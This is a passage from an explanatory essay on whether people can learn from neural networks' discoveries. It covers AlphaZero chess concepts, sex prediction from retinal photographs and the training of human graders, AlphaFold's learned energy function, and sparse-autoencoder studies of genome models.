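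The small number of puzzles also makes luck harder to rule out. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three, and for those results the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, which is still encouraging but much less decisive. A cruder check uses only the ten concepts where scores changed. If each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about one time in eighteen.

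Marking answers by AlphaZero's moves raises the same problem as grading Go players with a program, because the program's choices have not been proven correct, unlike the entries in an endgame table. McGrath and colleagues found that separate training runs could produce networks with opposite preferences. In a common position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave a similar probability to a different reply, though many players consider the two equally good. A student who learned one network's preferred reply would be marked wrong if the answer key came from a network that preferred the other.

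Those were the networks' top-ranked moves before any search. The grandmasters' puzzles came from full searches, and the researchers had discarded comparisons between lines of similar value, so this problem should be smaller in the trial. A player could still have lost a point for a good move that AlphaZero ranked second.

Outsiders can't easily settle these questions. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the researchers published the puzzles but withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. Someone could repeat the study with Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on the same design.

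The trial also falls short of Michie's highest grade, because AlphaZero did not express what it had learned as a rule. It provided moves, and the researchers' method selected and sorted them by idea. This gave the grandmasters more help than Go players got from AlphaGo's published games, but the trial doesn't show whether the sorting made any difference. Schut and colleagues reasonably call their study a proof of concept.

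### Later searches for concepts, and for words

Later chess studies have taken other approaches instead of repeating the trial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched a network that plays at grandmaster level without any search for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. They used sparse directions similar to those in the AlphaZero work. In early layers, the best of these directions recognised a concept about 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

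Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's later layers are "alien", and that better play comes with less human ways of representing chess. But their results could also arise if a layer close to the output keeps only what it needs to choose a move, because concepts that shaped the choice earlier may then be harder to detect. McGrath and colleagues had also found that some human concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero's later layers, but neither study shows that unfamiliar ideas replaced them.

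The researchers also tested the directions on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points for the six concepts. They take this as a sign that the network had memorised familiar patterns. They may be partly right, since the network also plays much worse in Chess960. But they had fitted the directions to ordinary chess positions, so accuracy may also have fallen because the directions don't carry over to Chess960.

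Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to supply the explanations in words that AlphaZero doesn't give. They showed language models positions reached after a chess program's best move and positions reached after a weaker one, and asked what distinguished them. The models had to write each answer as a short piece of code that a computer could check on new positions. One answer, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated one set of examples perfectly, but it was a poor explanation of the better move because it was also true in similar positions where the advantage had disappeared.

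Press and Golubev scored each explanation by its accuracy on the hardest of three groups of new positions. When they asked eight language models directly for explanations, the average scores ranged from 3 to 17 per cent. They then had each model propose general ideas, tested these on 200,000 positions, and kept the ones that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Explanations built from these ideas scored between 17 and 30 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 improved the most, from 3 to 30 per cent.

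Even the best score is low, and many of the ideas were familiar, such as having more pieces or both bishops. The method mostly described ideas in M ∩ H, the overlap of the two circles. It also doesn't examine the chess program's internals, and Press and Golubev do not claim that their explanations match the program's own reasoning. However, sets of ideas with higher scores tended to be better at identifying the stronger of two continuations.

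Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred the ones from the new method 60 per cent of the time, but the range of uncertainty was 49 to 71 per cent, so they may have had no preference. The players didn't solve new positions afterwards, so the study measured which explanations they found convincing, not whether they learned from them.

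## Eye photographs: a network saw what doctors could not, and people were then trained

In the AlphaZero trial, researchers could mark the grandmasters' answers only against AlphaZero's own moves. Medical records provide a better standard for checking answers. In 2017 researchers at Google reported that a neural network could tell men from women using photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its answers were easy to check because the records gave each patient's sex. Eye doctors had been looking at retinas since the mid-1800s and knew of no visible difference between men's and women's.

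### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from eye photographs, which are quick and cheap to take. They trained networks with 22 million weights each and averaged the results of ten. The training photographs came from about 284,000 patients in UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. They tested the system on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

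For sex, the system scored 0.97 in both groups on a measure called the AUC. This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to classifying about 91 per cent of photographs correctly. Some later papers misread it as 97 per cent.

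The system predicted other traits less well. The table gives results for UK Biobank.

| Trait | Result | Result without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Smoking | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | average error 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | average error 3.29 | 3.62 |

For each photograph the system produced predictions and nothing else. Ophthalmologists now knew that men's and women's retinas looked different, but not how.

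### How a heat map is made

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to cover each part in turn. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues trained their own network, which classified 82.9 per cent of photographs correctly. They centred a grey square on each pixel and recorded how much the network's score changed.

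Suppose a photograph has a male score of 0.90. Covering the optic disc, the pale spot where the nerve leaves the eye, lowers the score to 0.60. Covering the macula, which provides sharp central vision, lowers it to 0.80, and covering a patch near the edge lowers it to 0.89. The colours on the map show the size of these drops: 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01. In 120 real maps, Dieck and colleagues found a strong signal around the optic disc in 80 per cent and at the centre of the macula in about half.

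Poplin and colleagues used a different method, in which a network learns how much weight to give each region of the photograph and the weights are displayed as a map. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 of these maps for each trait without knowing which trait a map was for. In the maps for sex, they agreed that the optic disc stood out in 78 per cent and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks trained separately, so they do not reliably show how the system that scored 0.97 worked.

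Even a faithful map would show only which part of the photograph mattered. Both sexes have an optic disc, so a map that highlights it doesn't show how the network tells them apart. Men's discs might be larger or brighter, or the vessels might leave them at a different angle, and each of these differences could produce the same map. The same problem arises with the XOR network. When both inputs are on, switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1. In a network that detects whether both inputs are on, it changes the output from 1 to 0. A map showing only the size of each change would be identical for the two networks, though they compute different rules.

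Ophthalmologists proposed many explanations, including traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic one. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each of their cells switches one off at random, which might leave a pattern in the retina's light-sensitive cells. People with Turner syndrome who have a single X chromosome can't have this pattern, so a network that relied on it should not classify them as female. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs of their eyes as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

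They next marked the optic disc and the centre of the macula in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and distances overlapped too much between men and women to tell them apart. Finally, they looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with a high score and noticed a difference in the angles between blood vessels.

### From heat maps to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of investigation into a procedure. They used pictures of the network's behaviour only to form guesses, then tested those guesses on photographs the network had never seen.

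Their network was much weaker than Google's. It learned from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes and had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. Its heat maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and sometimes the centre of the macula. The researchers also had a program alter photographs step by step to raise the network's "male" or "female" output. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like structures, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The discs faded in the "female" versions.

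Delavari and colleagues used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences to look for, such as a larger disc or more vessel branches in men. Nine were statistically significant in a set of 100 photographs. When they tested those nine on 400 new photographs, five held up.

The table shows these five. An effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

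| Feature | Men (400 photographs) | Women (400 photographs) | Effect size in the first 100 | Effect size in the next 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points where vessels branch or end | 349 | 333 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Vessel branches | 351 | 335 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Brightness around the optic disc (0 to 1) | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Total vessel length (image units) | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
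| Vessel cover in the upper outer quarter | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five effects shrank in the second test. This is common when researchers keep only the results that look strong in a small sample, because some look strong by luck. The result for optic disc size would have seemed convincing after the first test, with an effect size of 0.71. In the second test, the effect size fell to 0.12, which was not significant.

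The remaining differences are small. If you picked a man and a woman at random, the man would have more branching and end points about 58 per cent of the time. Delavari and colleagues had found part of an explanation for how eye photographs can reveal sex, but their tests do not show that the network used these differences.

### Fifteen minutes of training

The researchers then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Everyone first looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's retina and one woman's, and chose the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes. A short presentation described and illustrated the differences, and then they judged 50 practice pairs, seeing the right answer after each choice. Finally, everyone judged 100 pairs without feedback.

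| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than guessing. Both improved by about 14 percentage points, far more than luck could explain, and the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to need long experience. Once researchers had done the hard work of finding a simple distinguishing feature, novices who had it explained to them quickly did as well as professionals.

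The AUC measures how often the man's photograph would be correctly chosen from a pair, so people's scores on this task are easy to compare with the networks'. People chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, about the same as the weak network whose behaviour had inspired the lesson. That is about a third of the way from guessing, at 50 per cent, to the 97 per cent reached by Poplin and colleagues' system, though that system was tested on different photographs.

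It is less clear how much of the gain came from the description. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice pairs, but Michie's test would need another group that only practised. The effect sizes are some reason to suspect that practice mattered. If the five differences were independent and people could measure them perfectly, combining them would give about 65 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because four of the five concern blood vessels and overlap. Yet people did slightly better than that by eye. They may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown larger differences.

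An earlier quiz suggests that practice alone isn't enough. Dieck and colleagues gave 210 people an online tutorial on vessel angles and 50 practice photographs with feedback. The participants then averaged 54 per cent on 50 new photographs. Judging single photographs is harder than choosing from pairs, but 66 per cent on pairs would still correspond to about 61 per cent on single photographs. A better lesson may explain the higher score, though the people and photographs also differed.

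### What later studies confirmed

Other groups have confirmed that networks can tell the sexes apart. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, who were clinicians, built a network without writing code. It had an AUC of 0.93 and was right for 86.5 per cent of UK Biobank photographs. On photographs from a London eye hospital, it was right for 85.4 per cent of those with a healthy fovea, the centre of the macula, but only 69.4 per cent of those with disease there. It was also right for 77 per cent of photographs that specialists had judged too poor to grade, so some of the signal survives in them.

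In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (2021), a network predicted gender from eye photographs with an AUC of 0.94 per person in a population with three ethnic groups. In *The German National Cohort* (2026), Roa, Beuse and colleagues reached 0.92 using about 153,000 photographs from a study across Germany.

The explanation has held up less well than the prediction. Roa and colleagues also measured about 28,000 photographs and found that women had slightly denser vessels, whereas Delavari and colleagues had described men's as more prominent. Both results can be right, because Roa and colleagues' figure covers only a ring around the optic disc, and Delavari and colleagues found no difference in vessel cover over the whole photograph. Roa and colleagues also had no data to correct for differences in eye length, which affects magnification. Still, it is too simple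 to say that men have more prominent vessels. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

Delavari and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, extended the method to eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and their better network had an AUC of 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. This is a guess from heat maps, because they have not yet tested it with measurements as they did for healthy eyes.

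### Race from X-rays

Turning guesses into measurements works only if someone guesses a feature that matters. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could predict patients' recorded race from medical images, which radiologists can't do. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author. On X-rays, including images from other hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

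The researchers tested several possible causes. Differences between groups in body size and disease rates explained little, since body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 and diagnoses with only 0.61. To test bone density, the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images, where dense bone shows up, and the networks still worked. No single region of the body accounted for the result. The networks even worked on some images that had been filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognise an X-ray.

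A heat map is little help when the signal is spread across the whole image. Ruling out causes one by one can also fail, because many faint cues could add up to a strong prediction, and removing any one of them would then make little difference. In 2024 the researcher William Lotter showed that the way hospitals take and process X-rays influences these predictions. This partly explains the predictions, but there is still no description that would let a radiologist do what the networks do.

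A network that can detect a patient's race, age or sex might also use that information when diagnosing disease. In *Shortcut or Overlap*, Sharma (2026) devised a test of this for age and sex. Like the AlphaZero researchers, Sharma represented each concept as a direction in a network's activations. Removing these directions lowered the AUC of glaucoma predictions by up to 0.09 in one dataset.

There are two possible reasons for this. The classifier may have treated older-looking eyes as diseased because glaucoma is more common in old age, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that removing signs of age also removes some signs of glaucoma. To tell these apart, Sharma paired patients with healthy people of nearly the same age, so that age no longer predicted the disease. Removing age and sex then no longer worsened the classifier's performance,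 which points to a shortcut.

That comparison had only 79 pairs. But in larger datasets, Sharma found no remaining loss above 0.005 AUC after matching people for both age and sex. The test also detected overlaps that Sharma had deliberately planted. The test can therefore show what information a classifier relies on, even when nobody can say which features the network uses to identify an "old" eye.

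### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should not rely on black-box models when the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for models that people can understand from the start. An explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead. Rudin also points out that heat maps for two different labels on the same photograph, "dog" and "flute", can look almost the same.

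*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. The rule wouldn't have stopped the retinal research, because doctors don't need a network to learn a patient's sex. But the rule raises the question of whether a readable model could have made the same discovery.

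Ophthalmologists could have found much of the difference between male and female eyes without a network. A Japanese group led by Yamashita measured about 40 features that ophthalmologists already knew how to define, and combined the useful ones in an ordinary statistical formula with an AUC of 0.78. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) reports that a later formula of this kind classified 80.4 per cent of photographs correctly. The paper compares this with 97 per cent for AI, but that figure is the AUC, not the percentage classified correctly. The networks with published accuracies were right for 83 to 87 per cent of photographs in their main tests, so the gap may be only a few points, though the populations differed.

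However, Yamashita's group looked for sex differences in eye photographs because Google's network had shown that they existed. A formula can only combine features that someone has thought to measure, and before 2017 ophthalmologists had little reason to measure 40 of them to predict a patient's sex.

Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets*, tried a design between a formula and a black box. Their network scores each small patch of the photograph separately and averages the scores. It did as well as the type of network Poplin and colleagues had used, and it needed no features chosen in advance. Its heat map is faithful because it shows the same scores that the network averages. Patches from the optic disc mostly pointed to male, and patches from the macula mostly to female. But a neural network still produced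 each patch's score, and the researchers could not say what it had detected there. This readable model could have discovered the effect, but people would still have had to search for the reason.

Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations is therefore weaker for research than for medical decisions. Delavari and colleagues could tolerate misleading heat maps because testing their guesses on new photographs exposed most of the bad ones. A doctor who relies on a heat map to decide whether to trust a diagnosis has no such test.

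The evidence is mixed on whether interpretable models diagnose as accurately as standard networks. In *This actually looks like that* (2024), a network that compares patches of a retinal scan with typical examples detected drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, about as well as standard networks. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) tested a model based on readable vessel measurements against RETFound, a large network trained on retinal images. Both were right for 91.1 per cent of images in one dataset, but in another the readable model scored 72.4 per cent and RETFound 80.6 per cent.

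The eight-point gap may not justify the black box under Rudin's rule. RETFound was one of the networks Sharma tested, and some of its accuracy on glaucoma came from recognising older patients. A fair comparison would first match the patients for age and sex, so that a readable model isn't penalised for failing to detect age.

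## AlphaFold and genome models: accurate prediction without a stated rule

The network that told men's retinas from women's gave doctors a one-word answer, and they had to search for the difference themselves. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, gives biologists much more detail. It predicts the position of nearly every atom in a protein, and biologists can check these predictions with laboratory experiments. But AlphaFold does not state a rule for how a protein gets its shape, and researchers still disagree about what it learned.

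### The shape and the reasons for it

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a particular shape. In 1973 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen summed up the evidence that, under the right conditions, the order of the amino acids is enough to determine that shape. Biologists want to know what shape a given chain will take, how it gets there, and why it settles into that shape. The usual explanation for why is that the chain moves towards a state of low energy, which depends on how its parts attract and repel one another and the surrounding water.

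A biologist can predict the final shape correctly without answering the other two questions. If the protein has a close relative whose shape is known, the biologist can copy that shape and will probably be nearly right, without considering any forces.

### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that made the system famous. In a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters had found but not yet released, its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

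AlphaFold 2 works in five steps:

1. It searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for pairs of positions that change together, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein.
3. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises it 48 times, using a different set of weights each time.
4. It turns the table into a shape. Each amino acid starts as a loose piece at the same point in space, and the network moves and rotates the pieces into place.
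5. It feeds the result back in and repeats the process, usually three times, then gives each position a confidence score from 0 to 100.

An invented example shows how the second step works. Suppose that four related proteins have these electric charges at three positions.

| Protein | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − |
| B | + | − | − |
| C | − | + | + |
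| D | − | − | + |

Positions 12 and 47 always have opposite charges. If they touch, a mutation that changes one charge would weaken the protein until a second mutation changed the other. Position 30 varies independently of both, so there is no sign that it touches either. Four sequences could show this pattern by chance, and AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 sequences.

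In the third step, the network compares pairs that form triangles. If position A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. An estimate of 14 would mean that at least one of the three distances is wrong.

AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from those that experimenters had already found. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the result as an implicit mapping from sequences to shapes, with no compact theory of folding behind it. AlphaFold's confidence score helps a user decide how far to trust each part of a prediction, but it doesn't explain why the protein folds that way.

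Jumper and colleagues also worked out what shape the network favoured after each revision of the table. For one bacterial protein, the network found the final shape almost at once. For a difficult coronavirus protein, it rearranged the parts through nearly all the revisions. These intermediate shapes record the network's calculation and need not match what happens in a cell. *Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such series of shapes do not simulate real folding. But *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the intermediate shapes did agree with folding experiments when Chang and Perez ran AlphaFold 2 without the sequences of related proteins.

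### What the successors changed

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less on related sequences and produces atom positions by diffusion, a method that starts from random positions and gradually refines them. In one standard test, it placed about 81 per cent of small molecules correctly without being given the attachment sites, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier program (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*).

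In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced another system, IsoDDE. It doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on combinations of proteins and small molecules that differ greatly from the training data, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. IsoDDE is proprietary, so outsiders can't freely run tests like those described below on it.

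### Evidence for a learned energy function

An energy function assigns a number to every possible shape of a protein chain, with the lowest numbers for the shapes the chain adopts. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like this. In their account, it needs related sequences only to find roughly the right shape among an astronomical number of possibilities, and then uses the energy function to improve that shape. They use "energy" loosely, for any score that is best near the true shape.

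To test the idea, they gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and a candidate shape, but no related sequences. They scored the candidate by multiplying two measures of the network's confidence by the similarity between the candidate and the shape the network produced. For example, if the confidence measures were 0.9 and 0.8 and the similarity was 0.95, the candidate would score 0.68. If the network produced a very different shape with the same confidence, and the similarity was only 0.4, the candidate would score 0.29.

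Roney and Ovchinnikov did this for 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidates, and compared the ranking by score with the ranking by true accuracy. The average correlation was 0.925, where 1 is a perfect match. A hand-designed energy function reached 0.760. AlphaFold 2 could rank candidate shapes well, but it predicted the same proteins badly when it was given neither candidates nor related sequences.

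This is good evidence that the network can assess whether a sequence suits a shape. Memorization of particular proteins is unlikely to explain all of this, because AlphaFold 2 also beat every other ranking method on proteins from the 2020 contest, which came after its training data. But a score can rank shapes well without behaving like physical energy. Testing whether it does behave that way requires changing the chemistry and checking that the score responds correctly.

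### Tests that broke the physics

Jeffrey Skolnick, a biologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and colleagues argued in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 mainly recognises known types of fold from evolutionary patterns and then makes small adjustments. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 200 proteins and protein complexes in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They replaced amino acids with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, such as large water-loving ones in place of small water-avoiding ones. AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins when 40 per cent of the chain was changed. Its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a good prediction when 20 per cent was changed.

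Feldman and colleagues compared these predictions with AlphaFold 3's predictions for the original proteins, not with experiments on the altered ones. They therefore had to assume that the changes would have ruined the real proteins, which is likely but not certain in every case. AlphaFold 3 was about equally insensitive to the changes whether or not its training data included a relative of the protein, which doesn't fit the simplest kind of memorisation.

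Masters and colleagues used a better standard for comparison. They studied CDK2, an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the eleven amino acids that touch the ATP and used AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs to predict where the ATP would go. They also ran physical simulations to see whether it would stay.

| Change to the pocket | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulation | Where the programs put ATP |
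|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | in the pocket |
| Replace with the smallest amino acid | 42% | in the pocket |
| Fill with bulky, water-avoiding ones | 0% | in the pocket or shifted but still near it |
| Replace with ones of opposite character | 0% | in the pocket |

The second row is weak evidence against the programs, since the simulation also left ATP in the pocket much of the time. The last two rows are much stronger evidence, and some of those predictions had overlapping atoms. In a larger set of 285 proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 also kept more than half of its correct placements, whichever change the researchers made. It did respond to some changes. For example, when the researchers gave ATP a large positive charge, AlphaFold 3 moved it partly out of the pocket.

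Proteins with two natural shapes provide another test, because a good energy function should favour both. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) used AlphaFold 2 and 3 to make more than 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins. The programs found both shapes for only 32, although most of the shapes were probably in the training data. They succeeded for one of seven proteins outside the training data.

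AlphaFold 2 could miss a shape because its search failed, which Roney and Ovchinnikov's account allows for, but its confidence scores are harder to explain that way. It often gave higher confidence to shapes that no experiment had found than to correct ones, and it ranked the lower-energy of the two natural shapes above the other only half the time, no better than chance.

### What happens inside

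In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for physics inside three systems, including an open copy of AlphaFold 2. They found a direction in the activations that represented electric charge, and used it to make the network treat parts of a chain as charged without changing the sequence. Giving two neighbouring strands the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart in one system's predictions. Opposite charges drew parts of the chain together.

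The networks therefore use charge in a way that resembles real attraction and repulsion. They could have learned this from the many known proteins in which opposite charges are close together, without learning a general law of electricity.

Mehta weakened AlphaFold 2's weights, mostly by scaling them down. The predicted shape of ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, unfolded in the same order as in experiments, while random changes of the same size produced only broken structures. This result is striking, but it comes from one protein. For a protein with two natural shapes, the method never produced the one AlphaFold 2 had missed.

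Even parts of the network that people designed for a purpose have proved hard to interpret. Khire and colleagues measured how often the distances represented in the open copy violated the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. The violations rose, fell, rose again and finally declined, rather than falling steadily as they should have if the triangle comparisons worked as one might expect. The researchers could not tell how much of this pattern came from the network correcting its geometry.

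Khire and colleagues point out that the two accounts of AlphaFold can both be true, and the test results are fairly consistent with this. Roney and Ovchinnikov withheld the related sequences, so the network had to judge each shape by other means. Masters and colleagues note that in the tests with damaged proteins, a database search would probably still find the same relatives, which would point to the old shape. When Feldman and colleagues altered the proteins, ESMFold, a similar program that does not use related sequences, changed its predictions much more than AlphaFold did.

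*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) concludes that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but that this function probably resembles the natural one only near stable shapes. That would make sense, since the training data consist mainly of proteins that fold and contain little information about chains that can't.

### What biologists gained without an explanation

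By 2021 experimenters had found the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, and finding each one could take months or years. AlphaFold's free database now has more than 200 million predicted shapes, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Biologists can use these predicted shapes to plan experiments. If they see a pocket in a protein, they can look for a drug that fits it, or change one amino acid in the pocket and see whether the protein still works. Researchers also use predicted shapes to interpret blurred or incomplete laboratory images of proteins.

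*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes drug-discovery studies in which researchers looked for new molecules that attach to a protein, starting from either AlphaFold 2's predicted shape or one found by experiment. The predicted shapes led to molecules similar in number and quality to those found with the experimental shapes, though nobody could say how the network had arrived at its predictions.

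AlphaFold is the strongest counterexample to the view that unexplained answers teach nothing. Biologists already know a lot about how a protein's shape relates to its work, so they can learn something from a new shape even without an explanation for it. A beginner with no theory of the cube, by contrast, learns little from DeepCubeA's list of turns. Michael Tyka's complaint that knowledge ends up in the network instead of in people is fair for the rules of folding, but much less so for the shapes. Still, biologists mostly learn about one protein at a time this way, and they need AlphaFold again for the next one.

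### Reading features with a sparse autoencoder

Some researchers hope to learn more general things from biological models by examining their activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the autoencoder has learned the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations (3, 4) as 3 × A + 4 × B, or as 5 × C, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both are exact, but the autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it scores C at 5 and the others at 0. Researchers then collect the inputs that give C a high score. If nearly all of them are places where a gene begins, they label C "start of a gene". To test whether the original network uses C, they can remove it from the activations and see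 whether the output changes.

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept defined in advance. But a person still has to recognise what the inputs that activate a feature have in common, which is much easier if the concept is already known.

*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applied the method to ESMFold. Removing features changed the distances between amino acids in the predicted shape 1.81 times as much as a comparable change elsewhere, so the network uses them. The features sorted proteins into known families no better than features from the language model that supplies ESMFold's input. The study tested how the program works and included no laboratory experiments.

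Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all kinds of living things. Its developers at the Arc Institute in California worked with the interpretability company Goodfire to train a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the autoencoder found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for places where proteins attach to DNA, and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes.

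Biologists already knew about all of these, but not that Evo 2 represented them. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how well they match known genomic concepts, so a feature for an unknown concept would rank near the bottom. The features could still help biologists find new examples of known things, such as unnoticed viral DNA in a genome. Experiments have confirmed that some DNA designed with Evo 2 is open or closed to other molecules in the intended pattern, but they tested the designs, not the labels on the features.

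### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

The best candidate for something new came from Pleiades, a model made by the company Prima Mente. It analyses the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Researchers trained a classifier on top of it to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how the two companies then looked for what the classifier relied on. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments. They had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours,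 but Goodfire found no earlier systematic study of it in Alzheimer's.

The researchers next built a simple statistical formula from 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. They did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cells the fragments came from.

| Measurements in the formula | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% range |
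|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but its range overlaps so much with methylation's that it may not be the better of the two. The formula with all three did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, which is weak evidence that it detects something specific to Alzheimer's. GEN reports that Pleiades detected 89 per cent of early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's cases, but that figure is for the whole model, so it does not confirm the finding about fragment length.

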